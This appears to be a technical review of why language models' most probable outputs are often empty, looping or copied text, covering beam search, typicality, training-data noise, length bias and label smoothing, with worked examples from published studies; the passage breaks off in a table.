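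The prediction is sound for plain sampling, where a repeat appears about as often as the model's probabilities imply. But GPT-2 Large already repeated itself about as rarely as human writers did. In Holtzman and colleagues' test, 0.22% of its plain samples were repetitive (about 11 of 5,000), compared with 0.28% of the human texts. A larger model therefore had little room to improve, at least in 200-token passages.

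Greedy decoding can produce repetition even when the model's probabilities are correct. For example, a model might correctly give a repeated word a 10% chance and split the other 90% among hundreds of new words, none above 5%. A human writer would use a new word nine times out of ten, but greedy decoding always picks the repeat because it is the most probable single word. More accurate probabilities would not change this. Better models might still loop less for other reasons, such as more confident predictions about what comes next, but greedy loops are a poor test of whether their probabilities have improved.

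### A greedy loop need not be the mode

Greedy decoding often misses the most probable sequence (the mode), so loops in its output do not prove that the mode is repetitive, though they are sometimes taken as proof. An output that is still looping at the length limit has no end-of-sequence token, so it is incomplete and cannot be the mode.

The probability of a whole loop also falls as it grows, even though each new repeat becomes more likely. In the document example, the chance of a third repeat after two is 90%, but the chance of ten repeats in a row is only about 1 in 29,000, and each further repeat lowers it by another 10%.

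The beam search results suggest that GPT-2 Large's mode is not a loop. Beam search output averages about 0.57 bits per token, so a 200-token passage has a surprisal of about 113 bits. For a beam of 64 to return an immediate stop, the stop must have ranked among the model's 64 most probable first tokens, which would make it vastly more probable than the 200-token passage. The exact searches by Stahlberg and Byrne and by Yoshida and colleagues also found many modes that were empty, cut short or copied from the request.

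A loop is more likely to be the most probable output when short outputs are excluded. Among texts of exactly 200 tokens, a loop at 0.6 bits per token is far more probable than a typical human passage at 3.6 bits per token, so the most probable text of that length could well be repetitive. Dividing log-probability by length has a similar effect. As highly probable repeats accumulate, the opening of the text contributes less to the average, so the loop's score can keep improving.

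This may explain a result from commercial software. Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, used a language model to document the code of financial systems, and loops under greedy decoding stalled 75% to 80% of their test runs. Beam search with k = 5 eliminated the loops when it stopped as soon as it had five finished candidates. When it kept searching for better ones, the repetition rate was 60%. They think the extra searching led back into repetitive text. If their software ranked candidates by log-probability divided by length, as many systems do, the extra searching would also have let loops grow long enough to outscore the finished answers.

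## The view that typical text is never the most probable text

On the typicality view, even if a model gave every text exactly the right probability, its most probable text would still differ from nearly all of its random samples. Model error would therefore explain only part of the gap between them, even though empty translations and endless loops look like signs of such error.

### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

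Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times and writes down the results in order. The probabilities are correct by assumption, so there is no model error to blame. Heads is the more probable result on every toss, so the most probable sequence is all heads. Its probability is

0.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 1 in 5 billion. One particular sequence with 80 heads and 20 tails has a probability of

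0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻²²

which makes all heads about a trillion times as probable. But only one sequence is all heads, and there are 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to arrange 80 heads and 20 tails. Together, those arrangements come up in about 10% of runs.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Probability of one such sequence | Number of sequences | Combined probability | Surprisal per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.32 bits |
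| 90 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.3% | 0.52 bits |
| 80 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 9.9% | 0.72 bits |
| 70 | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.5% | 0.92 bits |

About 97% of runs have between 72 and 88 heads. Someone who completed a run every second would wait more than 150 years, on average, to see all heads.

Sampling a token from a language model is like tossing a coin. A long random sample nearly always includes some of the less probable tokens, because they can occur at so many positions.

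The gap depends on total uncertainty, not just length. If the coin landed heads 99.9% of the time, 90% of 100-toss runs would be all heads, so the mode would also be the usual result, but only about 1 in 22,000 runs of 10,000 tosses would be all heads. When a question has one short answer, a model's mode can similarly be the same as its usual sample. The claim that typical text is never the most probable text therefore holds only when many different outputs are plausible.

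### The equipartition property and its assumptions

The coin's entropy is 0.72 bits per toss, which is also the surprisal per toss of a sequence with exactly 80 heads. In long random sequences, surprisal per token nearly always comes close to the entropy. Information theorists call this the asymptotic equipartition property. For n independent draws from a distribution with entropy H, and for any margin ε above 0,

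Pr( | −(1/n) log₂ P(y₁ y₂ … yₙ) − H | > ε ) → 0 as n → ∞

Each toss has a surprisal of 0.32 bits for heads or 2.32 bits for tails. By the law of large numbers, the average surprisal over many tosses settles near its expected value, the entropy.

The typical set contains every sequence of length n whose surprisal per token is within ε of H. For large n, it holds nearly all the probability and has roughly 2ⁿᴴ members, each with probability of about 2⁻ⁿᴴ. With ε = 0.17 bits, the coin's typical set consists of the sequences with 72 to 88 heads. At 1,000 tosses, the same ε covers more than 99.9999% of runs.

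By definition, the typical set contains only sequences with near-average surprisal, so it excludes the all-heads sequence, which has a surprisal of 0.32 bits per toss. Adding that sequence would raise the set's total probability by only 2 in 10 billion.

Unlike coin tosses, each token of a text depends on the tokens before it. The property still holds for dependent sequences if the process that generates them is stationary and ergodic. In a stationary process, the probabilities for the next token depend on the preceding tokens but not on the position in the text. In an ergodic process, a single sample, if long enough, reveals all the statistical regularities. H is then the entropy rate, the limit of the entropy per token as the text grows.

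Language models do not meet these conditions. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel et al., 2022) points out that the end-of-sequence token breaks ergodicity, because no other token can follow it. *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher et al., 2022), a companion paper by the same four researchers, adds that most neural models are not stationary either, because they can use arbitrarily long contexts. An entropy rate may therefore not exist.

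Length is another problem. The property describes what happens as sequences grow infinitely long, but many answers are only a few tokens long. It also compares only sequences of the same length, so it does not apply when comparing an empty answer with one of 50 tokens.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version that assumes neither stationarity nor ergodicity, only that the model's nonzero token probabilities stay above some fixed minimum. As a sampled text gets longer, its surprisal per token approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions that the model computed while generating it. This average varies between texts, so a page of legal boilerplate and a page of dialogue from the same model can differ considerably in surprisal per token and both be typical.

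This version applies to real models, but it no longer separates good text from bad. If a model is stuck in a loop where every token has a probability of 0.99, the surprisal and the entropy at each step are both close to zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, they differ by less than a quarter of a bit, so the loop counts as typical text by this definition.

### How much information people put into text

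The mathematics applies to any kind of token. To explain why people prefer some texts to others, Meister and her co-authors add a claim about language. According to their expected information hypothesis, text that people perceive as human-like has a total surprisal within some margin ε of the entropy H of natural language:

H − ε ≤ −log P(y) ≤ H + ε

They start from the premise that speakers want to convey information efficiently without being misunderstood. Very surprising words take more effort to process, and very predictable ones tell the listener little, so speakers should avoid both extremes. As support, they cite research across languages in which speech rate and information content trade off, as if speakers were aiming for a particular rate of information.

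To test the hypothesis, Meister and colleagues fine-tuned the medium-sized GPT-2 to write stories from prompts and used another model, BART, to summarize news articles. They generated texts with greedy decoding, several forms of beam search, plain sampling, top-k sampling with k = 30, nucleus sampling with p = 0.85, and a rule that selects the candidate most similar to other samples. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7 on two criteria, which for stories were fluency and naturalness. The raters saw 200 examples per decoding rule for each task. To estimate the model's entropy for a prompt, the researchers averaged the surprisal of 100 plain samples.

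The best-rated texts and the human-written ones clustered around this entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to have much lower surprisal. The human text and the three top-rated texts for each prompt fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than plain samples did, a difference significant at the 1% level. Texts inside this interval also had a higher average rating than texts outside it (p < 0.001). Dividing surprisal by length gave the same trends, so length alone does not explain them.

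The surprisal of human text would cluster near the entropy to some extent whatever speakers were trying to do. If a model's probabilities are right, human text is a random sample from the model's distribution, and its surprisal will usually be near the entropy. The same is true of coin tosses, which communicate nothing. The clustering of human text therefore mainly shows that the model fits the data well.

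The ratings provide more evidence about quality. They are good evidence that raters disliked text with unusually low surprisal, but very little evidence about text with unusually high surprisal. Most of the decoding rules favor probable text, so fewer than 5% of the rated texts had a surprisal above the interval. The reason raters disliked the low-surprisal text is also uncertain. Greedy decoding and beam search often produce loops in open-ended writing, so the raters may have been penalizing repetition rather than low information in general.

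### Locally typical sampling

A text can have an average total surprisal and still read badly, for example if a nonsensical first half is offset by a very predictable second half. Meister and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, local typicality, which applies to every token separately. A sequence is locally typical if, at every step t,

| −log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − Hₜ | < ε

where Hₜ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at that step. Each token has to be about as surprising as the model expects the next token to be. This definition needs neither stationarity nor ergodicity.

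The coin shows that typicality and local typicality can select different sequences. The surprisal of heads is 0.40 bits below the entropy, and that of tails is 1.60 bits above it. If ε is 0.5 bits, heads always meets the local condition and tails never does, so the only locally typical sequence is all heads, which is the mode. An ordinary run has an average surprisal close to the entropy because its many heads, each slightly below the entropy, balance its few tails, each far above it, but the local condition excludes the run because it contains tails.

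Locally typical sampling turns the definition into a decoding rule. At each step, the sampler computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by how close their surprisal is to that entropy. It keeps tokens from the top of this ranking until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold τ, then rescales those probabilities and draws a token. Nucleus sampling works the same way except that it ranks tokens by probability.

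In the earlier example "The cat slept on the", the entropy of the next word is 1.65 bits. "Floor" (probability 0.30) has the surprisal closest to this entropy, at 1.74 bits, followed by "mat" (0.50) at 1.00 bits, "sofa" (0.15) at 2.74 bits and "roof" (0.05) at 4.32 bits. With τ = 0.2, the sampler keeps only "floor" and drops "mat", the most probable word. With τ = 0.9, it keeps "floor", "mat" and "sofa", as nucleus sampling does with p = 0.9. In general, the two rules differ most when the threshold is low and the distribution is fairly flat.

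Meister and colleagues tested the rule on stories from GPT-2 Large and on summaries from BART, after fine-tuning both. Five crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5, with 200 texts per rule and task. The repetition score reflects how often a token has already appeared in the recent text, so lower is better:

| Source of the text | Story rating | Story repetition | Summary rating | Summary repetition |
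|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 4.12 | 0.28 | 4.31 | 0.13 |
| Beam search, k = 5 | – | – | 4.35 | 0.14 |
| Plain sampling | 4.13 | 0.26 | 4.29 | 0.14 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 0.35 | 4.31 | 0.16 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.30 | 4.26 | 0.15 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 0.30 | 4.27 | 0.14 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 0.31 | 4.32 | 0.15 |

The standard error is 0.02 for the story ratings and 0.03 for the summary ratings, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The raters did not clearly prefer the human texts. Locally typical sampling with τ = 0.2 had the highest story rating, but it scored 0.78 on MAUVE, an automatic comparison with human text, while nucleus sampling scored 0.95.

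The new rule's clearest advantage is that it is less sensitive to its setting. In stories, most values of τ kept repetition close to the human level, whereas many values of k and p did not. Nucleus sampling was just as good at a well-chosen setting such as p = 0.95.

Beam search produced summaries with a perplexity of 1.39, or about 0.5 bits per token, compared with 10.29, or 3.4 bits, for the human-written summaries. Text this predictable should seem unnatural under the expected information hypothesis, but raters scored it at least as highly as everything else. A news article largely determines what its summary should contain, so the most predictable summary may be an accurate one.

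### Plain sampling as the reference point

Applying the expected information hypothesis requires a value for the entropy, which Meister and colleagues estimated from plain samples. In *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (2023), Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues call this choice questionable because plain sampling produces rather poor text.

The perplexities from the locally typical sampling experiments support them. Plain samples had 4.7 bits per token for stories, where human text had 4.0, and 2.7 for summaries, where human text had 3.4. They missed the human rate by about 0.7 bits in opposite directions, so the average surprisal of a real model's samples may be the wrong target. This doesn't affect the coin argument, which is about a perfect model, whose plain samples would match human text.

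Arora and colleagues also object that local typicality wrongly implies that repetitive loops should sound natural. Once greedy decoding enters a loop, the entropy of the next-token distribution and the surprisal of each token both fall sharply. Surprisal therefore stays close to entropy, which makes the loop locally typical.

Their alternative, the stable entropy hypothesis, is that a decoding rule produces better text when it keeps the model's entropy within a band around the average for human text. To measure that average, they fed human-written passages to a model, recorded the entropy of its next-token distribution at each position, and smoothed the values over a few neighboring positions. The average over many passages stayed almost flat as the text went on, for five models and on tasks including text completion, dialogue and summarization. They set the band at 1.5 standard deviations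 around the average, which contained about 87% of the values for human text.

They compared many decoding settings on GPT-2 XL's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs. The more often a setting's text left the band, the lower its MAUVE score (correlation −0.92). The more often the text fell below the band, the more it repeated itself (0.96), and the more often it went above, the less it overlapped with the real continuation (−0.93).

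The theory also partly explains why beam search suits certain tasks. With k = 5, the entropy fell below the band at 59% to 69% of positions in text completion and 19% to 30% in dialogue, but at only 12% to 15% in summarization and 8% to 10% in translation.

These correlations do not show that low entropy causes bad text, because repetition makes the next token easier to predict, and a loop would therefore lower the entropy whatever started it. A decoding rule based on the band provides a more direct test. The rule normally takes the most probable token, but it samples when the entropy is too high and backs up to try another token when the entropy stays too low. On text completion, it chose the top token at nearly 60% of positions. Evaluators preferred its output to locally typical sampling in 57% of comparisons and to top-k sampling in 64%, though each figure comes from only 100 texts with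 two judgments per text. Most of the benefit came from sampling at high entropy. Without that step, the MAUVE score dropped from about 0.69 to 0.23, whereas without backing up it dropped only to about 0.65.

### An atypical mode need not be a bad one

Aboulalaâ separates the question of why a random draw almost never produces the mode from the question of why anyone would want to avoid the mode. The coin example explains only the first. All heads is unrepresentative because it suggests a coin that never lands tails, but it isn't defective, and it is the best choice for anyone betting on a single exact sequence.

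The same distinction applies to text. People can write a thank-you note in many ways, and most notes include some personal detail. The most probable note might be "Thank you for the lovely gift," which is plainer than nearly every real note but still usable. A perfect model could have modes like this for most requests, and some real modes are like this, such as Alpaca's sensible sentence about listening to music. Being the most probable also did not make a translation bad in Stahlberg and Byrne's fixed-length searches.

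Aboulalaâ argues that the most probable text is entirely predictable and therefore carries almost no information. This fits repetitive loops well but not empty outputs, because an immediate stop is not predictable. LLaMA-7B's average empty answer had 13.2 bits of surprisal in a single token, so locally typical sampling would usually exclude it for being too surprising rather than too predictable.

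Typicality therefore explains why samples miss the mode, but not why the mode is so often empty.

The position paper *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024) makes a related objection based on the training data. People do not normally write empty replies or repeat a sentence for pages, so such texts should not appear in the data, and it is unclear why a model of human language should have them as its modes.

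High entropy alone does not produce a bad mode. Suppose a dataset has a million equally common good answers to every request and no bad ones. An accurate model would give each good answer a probability of one in a million and the empty answer a probability of zero. The entropy would be about 20 bits, but the answers tied for most probable would all be good.

Eikema also notes that models for more constrained tasks do learn good modes, and asks whether other models could too with enough data and capacity. He doesn't think any existing explanation is complete, and he considers good modes possible but doesn't expect them.

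His objection to the typicality view assumes clean data, but real datasets often aren't clean. For example, Alpaca's training data included the "nooutput" tag, which was the model's most probable response to some requests.

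## The view that rare noise in the training data becomes the most probable output

A few bad examples can make a model's most probable output a bad one, even if the model learns its data perfectly, as long as the bad examples are nearly all alike. Yoshida illustrates this with a model that predicts the next frame of a television broadcast. Suppose one frame in 1,000 drops out and leaves a black screen. If more than 1,000 real frames could come next, all equally likely, each has a probability below 1 in 1,000, so the black screen is the most probable next frame.

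Yoshida and colleagues use the term "low-entropy noise" for this kind of contamination, in which bad outputs are rare but nearly identical to one another. If text datasets contain such noise, an empty or otherwise defective mode does not prove that a model has learned badly. One would also have to show that the most probable output in the data itself is good. They therefore propose judging a decoding rule by how it would perform on a perfect model of the training data, a test that searching for the mode can fail.

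### How little noise it takes

Suppose a request has N good answers, all equally likely, and M bad ones, also equally likely. If a share e of the training examples is bad, a perfect model gives each good answer a probability of (1 − e)/N and each bad answer a probability of e/M. A bad answer is the mode when

e/M > (1 − e)/N

which rearranges to

e > M/(M + N)

With ten bad answers, the threshold falls quickly as the number of good answers grows. The first and last rows are Yoshida and colleagues' own examples:

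| Good answers (N) | Example | Share of bad data that makes a bad answer the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Translating a three-part sentence | above 1/3 |
| 1,000 | – | above 1% |
| 1 million | – | above 1 in 100,000 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | Writing the abstract of a scientific paper | above 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ |

If one abstract in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's most probable output would be bad, but plain sampling would return a bad abstract only once in a trillion draws.

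The variety of the bad answers matters as much as how often they appear. If they were as varied as the good ones (M = N), they would have to make up more than half the data for one of them to be the most probable output. With 20 good answers and a single bad one, such as the empty answer, the threshold drops from a third to about 5%.

Thresholds that assume all good answers are equally likely are too low, because real answers vary in probability and a bad answer has to be more probable than the most probable good one. Yoshida describes a toy language of four-word sentences such as "Joe eats delicious toast." Each position has one common word with a probability of 10% and 90 rare words with 1% each. About two-thirds of sentences consist of four rare words, and each of those has a probability of 1 in 100 million. But the sentence made of the four common words has a probability of 1 in 10,000,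 so a single bad sentence would need about that share of the data to become the mode.

Some real datasets exceed even the higher thresholds. In the German–English part of Europarl, a collection of translated proceedings from the European Parliament, Yoshida found that about 0.39% of 1.9 million pairs match a German text with an empty English one. The empty text is the most common English text in the collection, and its surprisal is 8 bits. If blanks were equally common for every German sentence, a perfect model's most probable output would tend to be empty whenever translating involved more than eight choices between two equally likely options.

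Blanks may be rarer for long sentences, since half of the German texts with a blank translation have 35 characters or fewer. But far less noise is needed to make a blank the most probable translation of a long sentence. If a 500-character translation involved one choice between two equally likely wordings every 25 characters, there would be about a million versions, and a blank would be more probable than any of them if its rate were above one in a million. Alpaca's "nooutput" tag is common enough in the training data to have a surprisal of about 11 bits, which is less than that of many ordinary sentences.

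The same may be true of refusals. Yoshida points out that chatbots tend to phrase their refusals similarly, so a refusal could be the most probable output even when the model has only a 1% chance of refusing. An exact search would then return a refusal every time, even though 99% of random samples would be compliant answers.

Yoshida also sketches how the problem could survive post-training on human ratings. Suppose this training made a model reproduce the distribution of top-rated answers. A request for a sonnet might have 2¹⁰⁰ good answers, at one bit per word, so "I can't" would need a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to avoid being the most probable answer. For that, either the chance that the original model writes "I can't" or the chance that raters mistakenly give it top marks would have to be below about 1 in 10¹⁵. This is only a sketch, because training on rewards does not aim for that distribution.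 As Yoshida notes, a model gets just as much reward by repeating one top-rated sonnet.

### Noise that spoils samples and leaves the mode clean

Scattered spelling mistakes have the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a dataset of good 100-word stories in which each word independently has a 1 in 10 chance of a spelling error. A perfect model's plain samples would contain ten errors on average. The chance of a sample with none is

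0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 38,000. (The paper prints 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance of an error in every word.) The mode, however, would be free of errors. At each word, the correct spelling is nine times as probable as all the misspellings together, so any particular error makes the story at least nine times less probable.

This may be why sampling works well in practice. Low temperatures, top-k and nucleus sampling all reduce the share of improbable tokens, which removes much of the scattered noise. They can also remove informative but unusual words, which can have the same surprisal as misspellings. No common adjustment to search removes noise in the same way. Dividing log-probability by length penalizes empty outputs, but not copies of the input, which are about as long as proper translations.

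### Copied sentences in translation data

Copies of the input are a problem in translation data. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) plotted the probability of random translations against their BLEU scores. For one English sentence, they noticed a cluster of outputs with very high probability and very low scores, in which the model had repeated the English almost word for word instead of translating it into French. In two standard training sets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the "translations" shared at least half their words with the source.

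To test the effect, Ott and colleagues took English–German news data without copies and randomly replaced some of the German sentences with the English originals. With 1% copies, beam search with k = 20 lost 3.3 BLEU. With 10%, BLEU fell by more than half at every beam width they tried, and only greedy decoding lost less.

The model's token probabilities explain why wide beams produce the most copies. A copy begins with the first source word, which the English-to-French model gave a low probability, about equal to the share of copies in its training data. A narrow beam usually drops that word. But after about three copied tokens, the rest of the copy is almost certain, so a beam wide enough to keep the opening soon ranks the copy above the genuine translations. In that model's output, copies rose from 2.6% under greedy decoding to 3.5% with a beam width of 20.

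Removing the noise prevented most of the damage from wider beams. On a small clean dataset, a wider beam improved BLEU. On the full data, Ott and colleagues gained 0.5 BLEU by filtering out suspicious pairs and discarding any output that overlapped the source by half or more. The experiment is good evidence that low-entropy noise can cause search to fail. It is not direct evidence about empty outputs, because this beam search divided log-probability by length.

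Ott and colleagues also anticipated the central argument, noting that even a perfect model would return a copy if no single good translation were more common than copying. Their own models were imperfect, since random draws contained too few exact copies when the training data had little copy noise and too many when it had a lot. The total was right only when the researchers also counted partial copies, which the training data did not contain.

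The models also spread probability too thinly over translations. Two human translations of the same sentence into French scored 44.5 BLEU against each other on average, but two random draws from the model scored 28.6. This learning error lowers the probability of each good translation, which makes it easier for a copy learned from noisy data to become the most probable output.

### Searching for the best output of a fixed length

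If a few bad outputs merely sit on top of many good ones, excluding them should reveal a good mode. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the conditional mode, the most probable output with a given property. For a length of L tokens, that is

argmax P(y | x, |y| = L)

where "argmax" means the output y with the highest probability. They adapted their exact search to return only outputs of length L. Because fixed-length searches are slow, they stopped at 12 tokens, including the end-of-sequence token.

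One story concerned Sarah, who had received a telescope and went out every night to look at the sky. The fine-tuned GPT-2 had to supply the last sentence:

| Required length | Log-probability | Most probable ending |
|---|---|---|
| Any | −7.79 | (empty) |
| 5 | −9.14 | Sarah loved astronomy! |
| 6 | −7.97 | Sarah never looked back. |
| 7 | −8.59 | Sarah loved her new telescope. |
| 9 | −8.68 | Sarah was happy with her new telescope. |
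| 12 | −8.91 | Sarah was amazed by the beauty of the night sky. |

The seven-token ending is exactly what the human author wrote. For ten randomly chosen stories at three lengths each, all 30 conditional modes were grammatical and relevant.

The translation model's results were nearly as good. For ten random sentences with an empty mode, eight of the 12-token modes were grammatical, although the human translations had 25 to 35 tokens and something had to be left out. The other two broke off in mid-sentence. On a larger set with shorter human translations, of up to 20 tokens, the scores rose with length. BLEURT is a learned measure that tries to capture similarity of meaning:

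| Required length | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| 6 tokens | 0.3 | 27.7 |
| 8 tokens | 1.4 | 36.3 |
| 10 tokens | 3.3 | 42.3 |
| 12 tokens | 5.8 | 47.9 |

Yoshida and colleagues conclude that there are no further defects once the empty output is excluded, but one of their examples is an exception. For a sentence about Tata Steel possibly selling its Port Talbot plant, the most probable ten-token translation was "Chargé d'affaires a.i." This stock diplomatic title has nothing to do with steel and looks like another piece of low-entropy noise, perhaps from official documents. The most probable 12-token translation was a truncated but relevant sentence.

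Twelve tokens is also too short to test repetition properly, since loops become more probable with each cycle. Stahlberg and Byrne's fixed-length searches partly address this for translation, because their outputs were as long as ordinary translations and scored as well as those from beam search. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent exact search for long open-ended text.

The good conditional modes show that high probability and high quality can go together. Each has a tiny probability, like the empty output, so a mode is not bad just because it is rarely sampled. But they do not show that noise made the empty output the most probable. If a learning error had raised the probability of stopping immediately and changed nothing else, the modes at each length would be just as good. The story model may be such a case. Yoshida considers its training stories too clean to explain its empty modes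 and suspects that fine-tuning only partly erased GPT-2's earlier tendencies about when to stop.

### Guiding the search with a classifier

Length alone is not enough for LLaMA-7B, whose modes included copied requests and typesetting code as well as blanks. Yoshida and colleagues therefore added a classifier, a small network that estimates from a partial output whether the finished one will have a desired property a. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a partial output given a is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability of a given that partial output. Beam search can then rank candidates by

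log P(y₁ … yₜ | x) + log P(a | x, y₁ … yₜ)

For each candidate, the formula uses only the classifier's latest estimate, so its errors do not add up over the text.

They first used this to reach realistic lengths in translation. They compared it with a beam search that blocked the end-of-sequence token until the required length and then forced it. With k = 5 and the length of the human translation, the guided search found the more probable output for 62.5% of sentences and the forced search for 26.4%. The guided search also had a higher BLEURT score (63.9 against 59.9), while BLEU was about equal. Forcing the ending often left sentences unfinished. For a four-token ending to a story about a lottery draw, the forced search returned "I won the", while the guided search returned "I won!", which was thousands of times as probable.

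For LLaMA-7B, the desired property was a good answer. A separate reward model, trained to score responses, labelled outputs for 14,000 requests, and the classifier was trained on these labels. LLaMA-7B itself was not trained further. On 248 new requests, human raters preferred the guided search's output 55.0% of the time and ordinary beam search's 30.5%, and the rest were ties. Results were similar when GPT-4 judged the outputs.

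Avoiding blanks accounts for only part of this gain. When ordinary beam search returned some text, the guided output still had the higher reward score 59.9% of the time, against 19% for the ordinary output. This comparison is biased toward the guided search because the same reward model labelled the classifier's training data. The classifier also selected for general quality, so the result does not isolate the effect of excluding defective outputs, and Yoshida and colleagues call it suggestive for this reason. They also ran a compressed version of LLaMA-7B to save memory.

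### Empty modes without empty examples

Developers can delete empty examples before training, as Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) did with 4.5 million English–German pairs in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*. They then translated 200 test sentences in each direction using beam search with k = 512, and slightly more than half of the outputs were still empty. A model that fit the filtered data perfectly would have given empty outputs zero probability, so noise cannot be the whole explanation. Eikema cites this result against the noise view, and Shi and colleagues attribute the empty outputs to the training method and the way models represent the end of a sentence.

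Yoshida accepts that this is, strictly speaking, a model error but thinks it may be a sensible generalization. Filtering removes blanks but leaves truncated translations. In one Europarl pair, a German sentence meaning "And the song lyrics continue:" has the English translation "And". In another, a heading about European aid to Iran after an earthquake becomes "(1)". He argues that few people who had seen such examples would bet even $1,000 to win $1 that a test set contained no blanks.

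This reply explains why the probability is above zero, but not why it is so high. Shi and colleagues' German-to-English model gave blank translations an average log-probability of −9.41, or about 1 in 12,000 if the logarithm is natural. At that rate, the 4.5 million training pairs would have contained about 370 blanks, but they contained none. The bet is also about an unfiltered test set, while the model was trained to fit the filtered data.

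Truncated examples could still give a perfect model a bad mode, though a different one that contains only the first word or two of a translation. Stahlberg and Byrne barred the shortest outputs and found that many modes were still far too short, which fits this explanation. A learned bias toward stopping early would produce the same pattern, so the finding is consistent with both explanations.

### One observed output per input

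The threshold calculation assumes many answers to the same request, a small share of them bad. Eikema objects that real datasets usually contain only one answer per request. Strictly speaking, the best fit to such data would put all the probability on that answer, so the mode would be whatever the dataset contained.

Yoshida and colleagues mean a perfect fit to the wider population of texts from which the dataset was drawn. A dataset might contain only "Hello" as a translation of "Hola", but other translators would write "Greetings" or "What's up?", and a good model should give those translations some probability. They cite models' performance on unseen text as evidence that models can learn such probabilities from limited data.

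Low-entropy noise should be especially easy to learn in this way. An empty output or a fixed tag is the same string whatever the request, so a model can learn its overall rate from the whole dataset, but it has to estimate the probability of a particular good answer by generalizing from other requests.

Ott and colleagues found one sentence that let them directly compare the model's probabilities with frequencies in the training data. The sentence, a parenthetical note that the President had cut off the speaker, appears 798 times in their English–French training data with 36 different translations. The model's probabilities matched the frequencies of these translations rather well. Because the sentence is short and formulaic, the match provides little evidence about requests with millions of possible answers.

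Eikema doubts that models generalize so accurately in harder cases. He expects them to spread probability over too many continuations when the input is unfamiliar, which would lower the probability of each good answer. A small amount of noise could then become the mode, even if the same amount would be below the threshold in a perfect model.

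## The view that the model has learned the wrong probabilities

Shi and colleagues deleted every blank translation from their training data, but their models still often gave a blank the highest probability, so training itself can give bad outputs too much probability. A model can overestimate how often texts end early, spread probability over words that do not fit, or fail to distinguish a useful next step from several useless ones. The last error may also explain why recent reasoning models get stuck in loops.

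### Length bias

A model that generates text one token at a time cannot undo an early mistake in its probabilities. If it gives the opening of a text too much probability, the probabilities of the possible continuations still add up to that amount, even if every continuation is poor. Researchers call this label bias. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang illustrate it with a toy system that must translate the French "un" before it receives the next word, "hélicoptère". Suppose it gives "a" a probability of 0.7 and "an" 0.3. "Helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird" can all follow "a", so each of those translations gets about 0.23. Only "autogyro" can follow "an", so "an autogyro" keeps the full 0.3 and becomes the most probable translation, although it is wrong.

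Real translation models have the whole source sentence from the start, but the end-of-sequence token creates a similar situation. Nothing can follow it, so a blank translation keeps all the probability that the model gives to stopping immediately, while a proper translation shares the probability of its opening with every other translation that begins the same way. In Murray and Chiang's example of a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the end token ranked 622nd among possible first tokens, with a log-probability of −10.1. Yet the correct translation's total log-probability fell below that by its third token. Assuming natural logarithms, the translation's twelve tokens and end token would have needed an average probability of about 46% each to stay above it.

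A model that generates text token by token can avoid this mistake, because by the chain rule it can represent any distribution over texts, including one in which an empty text has almost no probability. But if the model overestimates the chance of stopping, no later token can offset the error.

Murray and Chiang corrected the bias by adding a constant to each candidate's log-probability for every word it contained. They tuned the constant on about 1,000 sentences. For their Russian-to-English system with a beam of 1,000, it was 0.56, which multiplies a translation's probability by 1.75 for each word. This raised the system's score from 3.7 BLEU to 25.7, slightly above the 24.9 it scored with a beam of 10 and no correction. Wrong lengths had therefore caused nearly all the damage from the wide beam. The correction does not show why short outputs were so probable, though, because a reward for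 length would work just as well if the cause were noise in the training data.

Murray and Chiang expected weaker models, trained on less data, to have more label bias, but their results only partly agree. A small French-to-English system lost 10.6 BLEU when they widened the beam from 10 to 200, but a system for the opposite direction, trained on the same small dataset, lost only 1.5.

### Label smoothing

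Some of the error in translation models was deliberate and came from label smoothing, a standard technique in translation that keeps the model from becoming overconfident. Ordinary training pushes the probability of each correct token toward 1, while label smoothing aims for about 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. This gives every token a minimum target probability at every step, including the end token at the first step, where it is never correct.

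Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, worked out what would happen if a model met this target perfectly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the blank translation would have a probability of at least

0.1 / 32,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁶

Each token of a proper translation would have a probability of at most about 0.9, even if only one wording were possible. A translation of n tokens could then have a probability of at most 0.9ⁿ, which falls below the minimum probability of a blank translation once n exceeds 120. The model's most probable output could therefore never be longer than 120 tokens, whatever the source sentence.

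In real models the minimum matters less than the cost to the correct tokens. Shi and colleagues trained the same German-to-English model with and without label smoothing and measured the average log-probability per token of the human translations. They used the averages to compare a typical 20-token translation with a blank:

| Training | Log-probability per token | 20-token translation | Blank translation | More probable |
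|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | −0.40 | −8.0 | −8.94 | 20-token translation |
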